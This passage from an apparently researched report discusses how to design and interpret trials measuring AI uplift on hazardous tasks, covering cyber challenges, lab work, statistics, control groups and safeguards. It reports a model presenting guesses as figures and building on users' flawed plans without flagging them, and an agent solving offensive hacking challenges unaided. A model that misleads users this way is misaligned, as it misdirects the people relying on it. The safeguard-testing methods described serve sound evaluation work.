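The AI models in this trial were chatbots, so people had to act on the advice themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including the two that almost no one in the trial had solved, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got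 stuck.

Sperisen and colleagues did not run a new trial with novices, but their result suggests that such a trial would now probably find little difference between novices and technical participants. Anyone who could install the agent would be likely to succeed on these challenges, and both groups would go from failing almost all of the harder ones to solving almost all of them. Prior skill might matter again on problems harder than these. The practice systems had known weaknesses and no defenders, and the researchers want future tests to include defenders who can notice and respond to an attack.

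A hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, provides evidence about more skilled people. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human teams competed against 120 teams of AI agents working under human supervision. Overall, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams it was only 1.69 times as high. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

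AI raises experts' solve rates by a smaller factor partly because those rates are already high. A team that already solves half of the challenges can at most double its solve rate, while a team that solves a tenth of them could improve tenfold. Speed has no such limit, and Hack The Box reports that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times as fast.

Teams were also not randomly assigned to use AI agents, so those that used them may have differed from the others in skill, money or enthusiasm. If the top 5% was calculated separately for each kind of team, it included only six AI teams. Hack The Box found the largest advantage, 3.89 times, on challenges of medium difficulty, and advises employers to give AI to mid-career staff first because they usually handle such problems. This advice goes beyond the data, because the difficulty of a challenge doesn't measure the skill of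 the person attempting it.

### Why the answer may change with the task

These results are less contradictory than they seem if the benefit of AI depends on both how often a person would fail without it and how often it turns those failures into successes. Experience lowers the first rate and usually raises the second.

An invented example shows how the two can combine. On an easy task, a beginner succeeds alone 20% of the time, and AI turns 40% of their failures into successes. An expert succeeds alone 90% of the time, and AI turns 80% of their failures into successes. On a hard task, the beginner succeeds alone 1% of the time and AI turns 5% of their failures into successes, while the expert succeeds alone 20% of the time and AI turns 50% of their failures into successes.

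| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, beginner | 20% | 52% | 32 points | 2.6 |
| Easy task, expert | 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.1 |
| Hard task, beginner | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6.0 |
| Hard task, expert | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3.0 |

With the same two people and the same AI, the beginner gains more on the easy task in both points and ratio. On the hard task, the expert gains eight times as many points, but the beginner still has the higher ratio.

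The evidence roughly matches this pattern. In the business exercise by Cruces and colleagues, which needed no specialist knowledge, less educated people gained more. Novices also seemed to gain more on RAND's easiest cybersecurity challenge. Experts seemed to gain more on difficult scientific problems, in OpenAI's 2024 study and the chemistry exercises for Mythos 5. But these studies differed in so many other ways that they can't confirm the explanation. A proper test would give people at several levels the same set of tasks, from easy to hard, with and without the same model.

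Experience probably raises the chance of a rescue, partly because experienced people ask better questions. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI noticed that its experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than its students did. This advantage may be shrinking, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handled poorly written prompts much better than 2025 models. But it hasn't disappeared. Anthropic's own STEM fellows found when testing Mythos 5.1 that they had to draw on their subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful information.

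Experienced people are also better at noticing when an answer is wrong. Mythos 5.1's calculations were sometimes off by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. When someone questioned an over-optimistic plan, the model often revised it immediately, but it did not raise the problem first. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Graders of an earlier trial also found that Mythos Preview developed users' unworkable ideas without telling them that the basic idea was flawed.

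Someone who can't spot such mistakes may do worse with AI than without it. The rescue calculation above leaves this out because it assumes that AI never causes anyone to fail. Experts have more successes to lose than beginners but are more likely to reject bad advice, while beginners may be more easily misled into wasting time on a plan that can't work.

"Experience" can also mean either knowing biology or knowing how to use a language model, and a person can have one without the other. In OpenAI's study, students used chatbots far more than experts did, and RAND's highest-scoring team knew models well but had no biologist. OpenAI found no link between previous chatbot use and accuracy, although it had too few people at each level of use to rule one out. In the two crop exercises, Anthropic removed much of the variation in AI skill by giving every biologist a partner who was good at using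 AI. The gap between specialists and generalists might have been larger or smaller if the biologists had worked alone.

### No laboratory trial with experts

All of these comparisons between experience levels involve work on a computer or on paper. No published randomised trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with hands-on laboratory work. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials recruited only beginners.

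The written trials are a poor guide to what such a trial would find. A trained biologist already has the practised technique that many of Active Site's participants seemed to lack, so AI would help less with technique. But the biologist would be able to carry out good suggestions that a beginner might fail to carry out at the bench. The biologist could also describe a failed experiment more accurately, which would give the model a better chance of finding the cause.

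Repeating the Active Site trial with experts would not show whether they gain more than beginners, because most trained molecular biologists could probably complete its routine tasks without AI. If almost everyone succeeded both with and without AI, the trial could detect only gains in speed. Nearly every novice would probably fail a task hard enough for AI to raise experts' success rate, as happened with RAND's harder challenges when people had only chatbots to help them.

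## How should participants' starting knowledge and skill be measured?

A trial that compares beginners with experienced people must first determine which participants belong in each group. Most published trials do this with an entry rule, but the people who qualify are quite different from one trial to another.

### Who counts as a novice?

Hong and colleagues admitted people to the Active Site trial only if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience. This rule limited participants' practice but not their knowledge. Half of them came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and 18% from the humanities and other fields. Seven already had a master's degree.

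Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds, and few of the ten people who answered the written questions had studied any science. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees of a national laboratory who had never done hands-on biology. Their rule about hands-on experience is the strictest, but people who work there may be unusually comfortable with technical instructions and unfamiliar equipment.

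These choices affect how many control participants succeed, and therefore how large the uplift looks. In the invented example below, three trials use the same model and task.

| Who the trial recruits | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology students | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| Other students | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| Half of each | 22.5% | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.6 |

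The mixed trial's ratio is much closer to the biology students' ratio because those students account for eight of every nine successes in its control group. A trial with a mixed sample, such as Active Site's, could therefore produce a modest ratio even if AI made complete beginners several times as likely to succeed.

After a pilot in which most control participants finished, leaving AI little room to help, Romero-Severson and colleagues think a good test is one that almost nobody in the control group can complete. But the control group's success rate is hard to predict from an entry rule. Hong and colleagues studied participants with less than two weeks of practice and planned for 18.8% of the control group to complete all three core tasks. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12%. The actual figure was 6.6%.

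An entry rule also can't show which participants gained more than others. For that, researchers need to measure each person.

### What each instrument captures

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported background | Degrees, courses and jobs | What people remember or can do |
| Experience survey | How much people have practised a procedure | How well they do it |
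| Knowledge test | Facts and concepts | Practised technique |
| Reasoning test | Ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems | Judgement within the field |
| Practical pre-task | Technique on one procedure | Planning, and other procedures |
| Questions about AI use | Familiarity with AI and attitudes to it | Skill at getting and checking answers |

Self-reports are easy to collect and can be informative. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, studied 36 students on a data analysis course, all of whom could use Google's Gemini assistant. Students who rated their own technical expertise more highly got better grades, while their ratings of their AI experience and communication skills did not predict grades. These kinds of expertise tended to go together, so the researchers could not fully separate them. Because every student had AI, the results show who did well with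 it, but they may not be the students who gained most from it.

Active Site's experience survey scored each participant from 0 to 30, with up to six points for each of the five laboratory tasks. The control group averaged 4.4 and the AI group 5.0, which is good evidence that the groups started out alike. The survey is less useful for ranking individuals. About half of the average score came from pipetting, and the median score for cell culture was zero in both groups, so someone with a total of 5 might have no cell culture experience.

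A knowledge test would help distinguish a knowledge gap from a skill gap, which matters when half of the sample has studied biology. Active Site's baseline tables cover education, experience, attitudes and personality, but not knowledge of biology. The test would have to be fairly easy. Control participants averaged 5.1% on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, even with the internet, so if it were used as an entry test, nearly every novice would score too low to be told apart. The questions should also avoid the trial's own tasks, or they will give participants hints about what to look up.

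Hong and colleagues measured reasoning with Raven's 2, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Participants averaged about 115, against a general population average of 100, so a typical participant would outscore roughly 84% of people. Although they were new to laboratory work, they were not novices at solving problems. Completing patterns is also rather different from working out why a batch of cells has died.

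### Measuring before the trial starts

Researchers should take all these measurements before they assign people to groups, because afterwards the AI can affect the results. Active Site often took them later. It collected its baseline surveys in the fifth of 39 sessions and gave the reasoning test at the end, when only 127 of the 153 participants took it. The delays probably did little to change people's answers about past experience or their ability to complete patterns. But the late reasoning test missed many of the people who had quit, and several days of using AI could easily change people's answers about how useful it is.

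The pipetting exercise, which participants had to attempt before the other tasks, is a clearer example of the problem. A machine checked the results, but they don't reflect starting skill alone, because participants did the exercise after being assigned to groups, and the AI group could use AI. That group typically passed in about two days with five attempts, compared with three days and eight attempts for the control group. If analysts treated the results as a measure of starting skill and adjusted for them, they would subtract some of the uplift they were trying to measure.

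Ma and colleagues used a better design. Before the graded assignments, students spent about 15 minutes on each of four data tasks. Half of the class did the first two without AI and the other half did the last two without it, so every student produced some unaided work. A laboratory trial could similarly give all participants a short, harmless exercise without AI before assigning them to groups. The exercise would give participants slightly more experience, but equally in both groups.

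### How uplift depends on starting level

Once each person has a starting level, the standard model for a trial's results is:

score = a + b × AI + c × starting level + d × (AI × starting level)

"AI" is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for people in the control group. The number a is the expected score of someone at starting level zero without AI, and c is the number of points each extra unit of starting level adds without AI. Uplift is b + d × starting level. If d is zero, everyone gains the same from AI. If d is positive, people who start higher gain more, and if it is negative, they gain less. Statisticians call d an interaction.

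Suppose a is 20, b is 15, c is 4 and d is −1, and starting levels run from 0 to 10.

| Starting level | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 65 | 5 |

Readers can easily misread b because its meaning depends on how the researchers record starting level. Here b is 15, the uplift for a complete beginner. If they subtracted the average starting level, 5, from each participant's level, the same data would give a b of 10, the uplift for an average participant. Reading 15 as the average uplift would overstate it by half.

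When the outcome is success or failure, researchers usually model the odds of success instead of a score. d then describes how the odds ratio changes with starting level. In either case, d doesn't show that experience causes the difference in AI's effect, because researchers can randomly assign access to AI but not past experience.

### Why d needs a much larger sample

Most uplift trials are too small to estimate d well. Gelman (2023) explains why with simple arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

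Suppose a trial gives AI to half of its N participants, and each group is half beginners and half experienced people. The average uplift is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. To estimate d, researchers calculate the uplift separately for beginners and experienced people and subtract one from the other. This uses four averages, each from N/4 people, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

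The difference in uplift between two kinds of people is also likely to be smaller than the average uplift. If one kind gains 25 points and the other gains 15, the average uplift is 20 but the difference is only 10. With an estimate half as large and a standard error twice as large, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is a quarter of what it is for the average. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to restore that ratio.

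The number 16 depends on that assumption about size. If the gains were 30 and 10 points, the trial would need four times as many people as it needs for the average uplift, and if they were 40 and zero, it would need no more people. The estimates for RAND's easiest cybersecurity challenge were 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If those were the true gains and the two kinds of participant were equally common, the trial would need about three times as many people. A fairly large trial could therefore detect strong moderators, but not most moderate ones.

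A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average uplift has about a 10% chance of detecting a difference in uplift half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates reach statistical significance. By Gelman's rule, the earlier 124-person trial, which could detect a rise from 10% to 30%, would need roughly 2,000 people to have the same chance of detecting a difference in uplift half as large. A similar calculation on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, starts from a study of a single group. If that study had 100 people, a new one would need 800 to detect a moderator that cut the effect by 70%.

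Poor measurement makes a moderator even harder to detect, as a reader points out in a comment on Gelman's post. If half of the variation in an experience survey's scores were random noise, a trial would need about twice as many people to detect the same moderator. Splitting people into "high" and "low" halves also discards information. For a trait that follows a bell curve, this can reduce precision as much as losing about a third of the participants.

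### Active Site's subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues tested whether several traits changed the uplift, but could do so only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. The table shows how the odds of success changed in each group when a trait was one standard deviation higher. The ratio is the AI group's figure divided by the control group's, so a ratio of 1 means the trait made no difference to the uplift. P is the probability of a ratio at least this far from 1 by chance alone.

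| Trait | Odds ratio, control group | Odds ratio, AI group | Ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| AI experience | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

None of the traits made a statistically significant difference to how much AI helped, but the intervals are wide enough to include large differences. On the experience survey, one standard deviation below average is a score of about zero, and one above is about 9 out of 30. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. If that was the effect for someone with average experience, a ratio of 0.68 per standard deviation would mean that AI multiplied the odds by about 2.6 for people with no experience and 1.2 for people who scored 9.

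At the low end of the interval, a ratio of 0.34, AI would multiply the odds by about 5 for people with no experience and would harm those who scored 9. At the high end, a ratio of 1.36, more experienced people would gain more. The trial's results are consistent with both possibilities, and halving the width of the intervals would take about 600 participants.

The entry rule partly caused this uncertainty. About 84% of participants scored 10 or less on the 30-point survey, so the trial could only compare people with no experience to people with a little, and it provides almost no evidence about people with more.

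Higher scores on the reasoning test were associated with success to almost the same degree in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the control group and 1.84 in the AI group. Only the control group's result was significant at the 5% level (P = 0.020, compared with P = 0.075 in the AI group), because the AI group's estimate was slightly lower and less precise. The results therefore do not show that AI makes up for weaker reasoning ability.

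Some researchers see that one effect is significant and another is not, and conclude that the effects differ. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions. Researchers should test the difference itself, as Hong and colleagues did (P = 0.90). The best reading of their result is that good reasoners did better in both groups. With both groups combined, if a participant with an average reasoning score had a 50% chance of success, one who scored a standard deviation higher would have about a 66% chance. This doesn't prove that AI can't replace reasoning, because the interval around the ratio is so wide.

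### Skill at using AI

The estimate for AI experience suggests that people who had used AI more before the trial gained less from using it. This may well be chance, but many researchers expect the opposite. One practitioner at an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, predicted little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

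Participants' skill at using AI can distort a trial's results. If they are much better or worse at it than the people the trial is meant to represent, the measured uplift may not apply to those people. If one group happens to be more skilled than the other, the comparison between them is misleading. To address these problems, the practitioners suggested screening people during recruitment, stratifying assignment, training participants, and adjusting the results afterwards.

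Screening makes it clear whom the results apply to, but leaves fewer people to choose from. In stratified assignment, researchers sort people by AI experience and then randomly assign them within each level, so that every level is split evenly between the groups. Active Site stratified only by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to manage laboratory space. Its groups were similar on most measures, but 12 people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group. Gaps like this can arise by chance, and stratification prevents them for traits that researchers choose in advance.

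Active Site gave all participants an AI lesson with exercises on prompting, documents, images and dealing with false answers. Training reduces the differences between people, but the trial then measures uplift for trained users, who may do better than the public. Training may also not teach the skills that matter most. Ma and colleagues found that live demonstrations and practice could improve students' prompts, but thought that learning to evaluate the answers would probably take guided practice and feedback.

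Adjusting afterwards means including AI skill in the analysis as another starting level. This works only if AI skill is measured well, and the obvious measures are weak. How much people use AI is a poor guide to their skill, since people who are stuck may write many prompts. In the Active Site trial, some people hardly used the models while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words), and heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

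It is also hard to separate skill at using AI from knowledge of the subject. In the data analysis course, students with more technical expertise wrote clearer prompts, gave the assistant the context it needed and asked it for alternatives. Less expert students mostly used it to fix immediate problems. On a task in another field, some of the stronger students might have looked like ordinary users. To measure AI skill separately, researchers could have everyone use a model on a harmless, equally unfamiliar task before assigning participants to groups. They would have to repeat this for each new trial, since people's familiarity with AI changes within months.

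### What makes an expert baseline fair?

Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control group from a baseline, a reference point that helps readers judge the size of a result. Researchers don't randomly assign people to be experts, so any difference in conditions can affect the comparison.

The most obvious difference in testing conditions in the study by Zhang and colleagues was that novices had much longer per question than experts. Giving both groups equal time is the fairest test of ability, but scores with extra time are also useful because a real novice might be willing to spend longer. Zhang and colleagues could report both by also comparing the answers novices had recorded after 30 minutes with the experts' final answers.

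Which tools the experts should have depends on the question. Comparing novices who have AI with experts who have the internet but no AI shows whether a novice with AI can do what used to take training. To find out whether training still gives people an advantage, researchers need to give the experts the same models as the novices.

Novices and experts should also have matching incentives. Zhang and colleagues paid their novices by the hour. A fixed fee per question would give experts a reason to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers would encourage them to check everything. The simplest solution is to offer both groups the same kind of reward for accuracy, large enough for the experts to care.

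Readers can't judge any of this unless researchers report it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe who the people in a human baseline were, how they were recruited, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what the researchers did to get their best performance. Few researchers in other areas of AI give this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well models understand images, of which 49 included a human baseline and only one stated how much time the participants had.

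## How should an uplift trial for hazardous tasks be designed?

Before the first participant arrives, researchers have already made most of the choices that determine what an uplift trial can show. Published advice on these choices is recent and largely untested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results, but covers uplift trials only in an appendix of preliminary guidance, based on interviews with people who have run such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials of any AI system, but nobody has tested whether following them improves research. The recommendations from Los Alamos are based on one pilot with ten people.

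Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, seven of which looked at potential misuse, and didn't expect to publish three of them. Only one practitioner worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers test models before release. The table lists the nine problems that came up and some of the proposed remedies.

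| Stage | Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The task may not resemble real misuse | Shared libraries of tested tasks |
| Design | Ordinary tools now contain AI, so it is unclear what the control group should use | Common conventions for control groups |
| Recruitment | Researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about | Natural experiments, such as staggered product launches |
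| Recruitment | Participants vary in their skill with AI | Screening, training and stratified assignment |
| Running the trial | The model changes partway through | Access to fixed versions of models |
| Running the trial | Control participants use AI, or participants share what they learn | Monitoring, separation and blocked websites |
| Running the trial | People's expectations of AI affect their work | Further analysis after the trial |
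| Reporting | Commercial and security concerns keep details secret | Advisory boards and tiered access to information |
| Reporting | Results go out of date | Shared tasks and fixed versions, which make comparison easier |

Some practitioners also suggested running AI agents through a pilot, to find badly designed tasks cheaply before recruiting people.

Natural experiments are the least promising of these remedies for hazardous tasks. A company that launches a product in stages can compare office workers who have it with those still waiting, but it has no way to count how many people in each group could carry out a dangerous procedure.

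### Choosing a harmless stand-in

Researchers first need to decide whose misuse they are modeling. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A description like this rules out tasks that need expensive equipment and also affects what to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that for a lone actor hoping to cause a disturbance, it may be enough to record whether participants finish in a fixed time. If the imagined actor needs a certain quantity of a substance, researchers should measure how much of a harmless equivalent each participant produces.

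Nobody can ethically ask novices to make something dangerous, so participants work on a stand-in, a harmless task that needs similar skills. According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, a good one has five qualities, in this order of importance:

- *Safe.* It uses no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake could create a hazard. A set of harmless materials fails this test if they become dangerous when mixed, even if the procedure never calls for mixing them.
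- *Resolving.* Few or none of the control group can finish it, which leaves room for AI to help.
- *Representative.* It resembles something the imagined actor would have to do, with equipment they could plausibly get. The choice of equipment matters because the AI in the early Los Alamos sessions often gave poor advice about particular machines.
- *Segmented.* It divides into parts, and people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before.
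- *Objective.* Success depends on a measurement, such as the density of a liquid sample, and not on an observer's opinion that someone got "a high yield".

A resolving task must also be one that some people can finish with AI. The three core tasks in the Active Site trial came close to meeting the Los Alamos definition, but almost nobody in the AI group completed all three either. Measuring how far people get through the segments gives some information even when almost everyone fails the whole task.

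The Los Alamos pilot shows how useful this can be. The table counts every attempt at each day's work, including second attempts.

| | Control group: passed | AI group: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Day 2 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Day 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

Eight of the nine failures happened on the second day, so a larger trial should look for an effect of AI there. The third day may have been easy, or it may have looked easy because only people who had passed the second day attempted it. Giving everyone suitable materials on the third morning would have shown which was true. Even objective daily checks can measure the wrong thing, since some people passed all three days without producing the protein.

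Splitting the task into segments makes a trial less realistic, however. A novice working alone has to deal with the effects of earlier mistakes, and noticing and repairing them may be the hardest part of the project. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* described a choice between following a whole process and studying one step closely. A reasonable compromise is to let people continue with their own materials, give replacements only to those who fail, and record who needed them.

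Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a task that is both resolving and representative without trying many. They recommend starting with a representative task and making it harder by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. This takes less work, but the result depends partly on the obstacle. A mislabelled sample tests whether people can diagnose a fault, and AI might help with that much more, or much less, than with the original procedure. Shortages of time and supplies are easier to defend because a real novice would probably face them.

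Written and computer-based tasks, like those used by Zhang and colleagues, avoid most safety and equipment problems. But many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered such tasks "highly dubious" as a guide to realistic threats.

### Can researchers test whether a stand-in is good enough?

Vaccaro and colleagues want to replace some of this judgement with measurement. They would score each task on features such as its complexity, the biology or programming it involves and how easily someone could detect it, then use a formula to calculate how similar the stand-in is to the dangerous task. In their worked example, which uses 18 features, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is a valid guide.

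The approach is worth trying, but the 88% is only an illustration, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the numbers in the formula that turns similarity into a probability. With those numbers, a stand-in with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

The paper's standard for a valid stand-in is also unclear. In the main text, results on the stand-in must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which would explain only about 6%.

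A deeper problem is that the method in the appendix requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which may be too dangerous to run. The main text proposes first checking stand-ins against other harmless tasks. This could show that a stand-in predicts uplift on similar safe work, but researchers would still have to assume that the same is true for dangerous work. Until someone gathers such data, the best available check is probably to ask experts before the trial how well the task represents the threat, as one practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues.

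### What the control group may use

Measured uplift depends on which tools the control group has, and control participants always have some. One of the practitioners pointed out that programmers already had software that completed lines of code before they had AI assistants such as Copilot.

Some trials try to limit the control group to the online resources of an earlier year. Anthropic, for example, has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*. This is becoming harder because search engines now show AI-written answers, which researchers can block, and many websites contain AI-written text, which they can't remove completely.

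Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet of 2023, 20% with today's search engines, and 30% with a new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2023 internet, which better measures how much AI has added since then, and 10 points over today's search engines, which better measures how much this model adds to what people already have. If researchers always use the newest tools for comparison, every model may seem to add little while the total effect keeps growing. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with two control groups could measure both effects, but it would need more participants.

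Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the control group on participants' devices and on the laboratory network. Control participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. These rules stopped them from getting outside help, including from someone with a chatbot, but also stopped them from asking strangers questions, as a real novice could. If AI is the only way to get questions answered, it may look more useful than it would to someone who can also ask a person.

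### Cheating and sharing

Contamination is a bigger risk in an uplift trial than in most drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and a fifth of the control group secretly use it with the same benefit, the control group's success rate rises to 14% and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

Researchers can supply the devices, monitor their use and ban homework, as they did in the Active Site trial. Some practitioners also recommend an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The amnesty depends on honesty, but participants have less reason to lie once they have been paid.

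How to handle participants who admit to cheating is less clear. Practitioners suggested excluding them, but they may be the ones who were struggling. In the example above, if everyone who cheated would have failed alone, excluding them would raise the control group's success rate from the true 10% to 12.5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, then checking separately how much rule-breaking changes the result. This is safer because researchers can't tell which cheaters would have failed alone.

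Participants can also affect each other without cheating. They may swap tips during a break, or one person may contaminate a shared workspace and ruin the next person's samples. Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate spaces, which made it harder to share advice. But faulty equipment in one space would then hinder only one group, and the difference could look like an effect of AI. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking the equipment regularly and recording faults.

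Whether participants should work alone depends on the threat being studied. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart because they had a lone actor in mind. A trial about groups should let people work together and assign whole teams to use AI or not, so that advice stays within a team. It needs many teams, because twenty people in four teams provide much less evidence than twenty people working alone.

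Paskov and colleagues found that this conflict between realism and control came up repeatedly. A study that lasts for months and lets people work as they normally would is more realistic, but it gives them more chances to share advice or use forbidden tools. A short study in a locked-down room prevents most of this, but may have little in common with how people use AI.

### Which model, and with which safeguards?

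A developer can change an AI model during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same. One practitioner planned a cybersecurity study using public models, then noticed many more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model. Of the nine problems in the table, Paskov and colleagues considered only this kind of change largely new to trials of language models.

If some participants have the old version and others have the new one, they no longer receive the same treatment. If everyone changes at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. The practitioners therefore want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

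Hong and colleagues made the opposite choice and added new models as they came out. The AI group had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Adding models was realistic, since a motivated novice would probably switch to a better one, but it makes the result hard to attribute to any one model. It also makes the tasks harder to compare, because participants started them at different times and may have had better models for the later ones.

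Letting participants choose among several models creates a similar conflict. They can ask one model to check another's answer, which may improve their results, but a developer deciding whether its own model is safe to release needs to know what that model contributed.

Researchers should record the model's exact version, its settings and tools, any hidden instructions and the date of every change. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting. A full record helps readers see why two trials might produce different results, though NTI cautions that good records can't prove that two methods measure the same ability.

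The record should also show which safeguards were on. A trial with safeguards on tests the product the public would use, while a trial with them off comes closer to testing what the model could do for someone who got past them. If a trial with safeguards on finds no uplift, the model may have been unable to help, or it may have refused.

Hong and colleagues turned off the developers' safety classifiers, which was sensible for a study of what models can add. Models may still refuse some requests because developers also train them to do so, so researchers should count refusals even with the classifiers off. A trial could give one group the protected model and another the unprotected one. The difference would show how much the safeguards protect against ordinary users, but not how well they hold up against someone skilled at getting past them.

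### Training and the design of the interface

Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants should have training or experience with AI if the aim is to find the most a model can do. Many had seen people use AI less than expected, and some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot they could search the web.

Training can bias the comparison if only the AI group receives it, because it may also teach some biology. The simplest solution is to train everyone before assigning them to groups, as Hong and colleagues did. Their training used general examples related to biology and none from the study's tasks.

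The advice on interfaces is harder to reconcile. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same screen layout but disabling the AI features for the control group. Otherwise, one group might do better just because its software is easier to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends making AI tools easy and enjoyable to use, and suggests that live video from the workbench might help with troubleshooting.

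Whether to give the AI and control groups similar interfaces depends on the trial's purpose. Matching them helps isolate the model's contribution. But a convenient interface is part of what makes a chatbot useful, so for decisions about a product's risk, it makes more sense to give the AI group the best version available and count the interface as part of the effect. The control group should still have well-designed search tools.

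### Who can be blinded?

Participants in an uplift trial can't be blinded (kept unaware of which group they are in), because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Someone with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, or stop thinking for themselves because they expect the AI to do the thinking. Someone without it may feel cheated and give up.

A study of how AI affects users can treat participants' expectations about AI as part of the effect, because people outside a trial have expectations too. These expectations are more of a problem when researchers want to isolate the model's ability, or to compare trials that described AI to participants in different ways.

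Researchers can blind the people who judge the results, as they did in the Active Site trial. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code and used an invented name in the laboratory. The analysts wrote their analysis code before learning who had used AI.

Blinding is harder with written plans because graders may recognise a chatbot's style. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises removing identifying information, shuffling the answers and measuring how well graders agree. It suggests setting a minimum agreement score, such as 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement doesn't prove that graders are unbiased, since they could all favour the same style. Asking graders afterwards to guess which participants used AI would show how well the blinding worked.

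Close observation also conflicts with blinding. Romero-Severson and colleagues want staff to watch participants at all times, for safety and to learn how people use AI. They consider these observations as important as the numbers, and argue that studies should aim to describe what happens in rich detail instead of formally testing whether uplift occurred. But staff watching that closely will see who has a chatbot, and may unintentionally give one group more help. A trial can combine close observation with blinding if the observers follow strict rules about when to step in and do no scoring. Description is especially valuable in a small pilot, but on its own it can't show that AI caused the difference between two groups.

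### Standing in for a malicious actor

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or staff as substitutes. Employees of an AI company are easy to recruit but may be much better with technology than the people they stand in for. People with a security clearance can work with sensitive material, but they may know too much about the subject. Colleagues may also find it easier to share answers because they know each other.

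Motivation is even harder to imitate than background. A determined attacker might persist through months of failure, while a trial participant can quit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests a fair hourly wage with bonuses for reaching milestones. The bonus in the Active Site trial depended on completing the study, which gave participants a reason to keep attending but less reason to keep trying after a failed experiment.

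Larger bonuses give control participants a reason to use AI secretly, and could tempt people to hurry through safety steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against paying so much that people feel unable to refuse or leave. They also think money may attract people who approach the work differently from other volunteers. Several small bonuses for verified progress are probably better than one large prize, since each gives less reason to cheat and beginners have a realistic chance of earning some.

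### Ethics review

An ethics committee should review the plan before recruitment begins. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this even where the law does not require it. Both their pilot and the Active Site trial had such a review, and participants in both gave written consent and completed safety training. Consent for an uplift trial should also cover recording participants' conversations with the AI, which may contain personal information.

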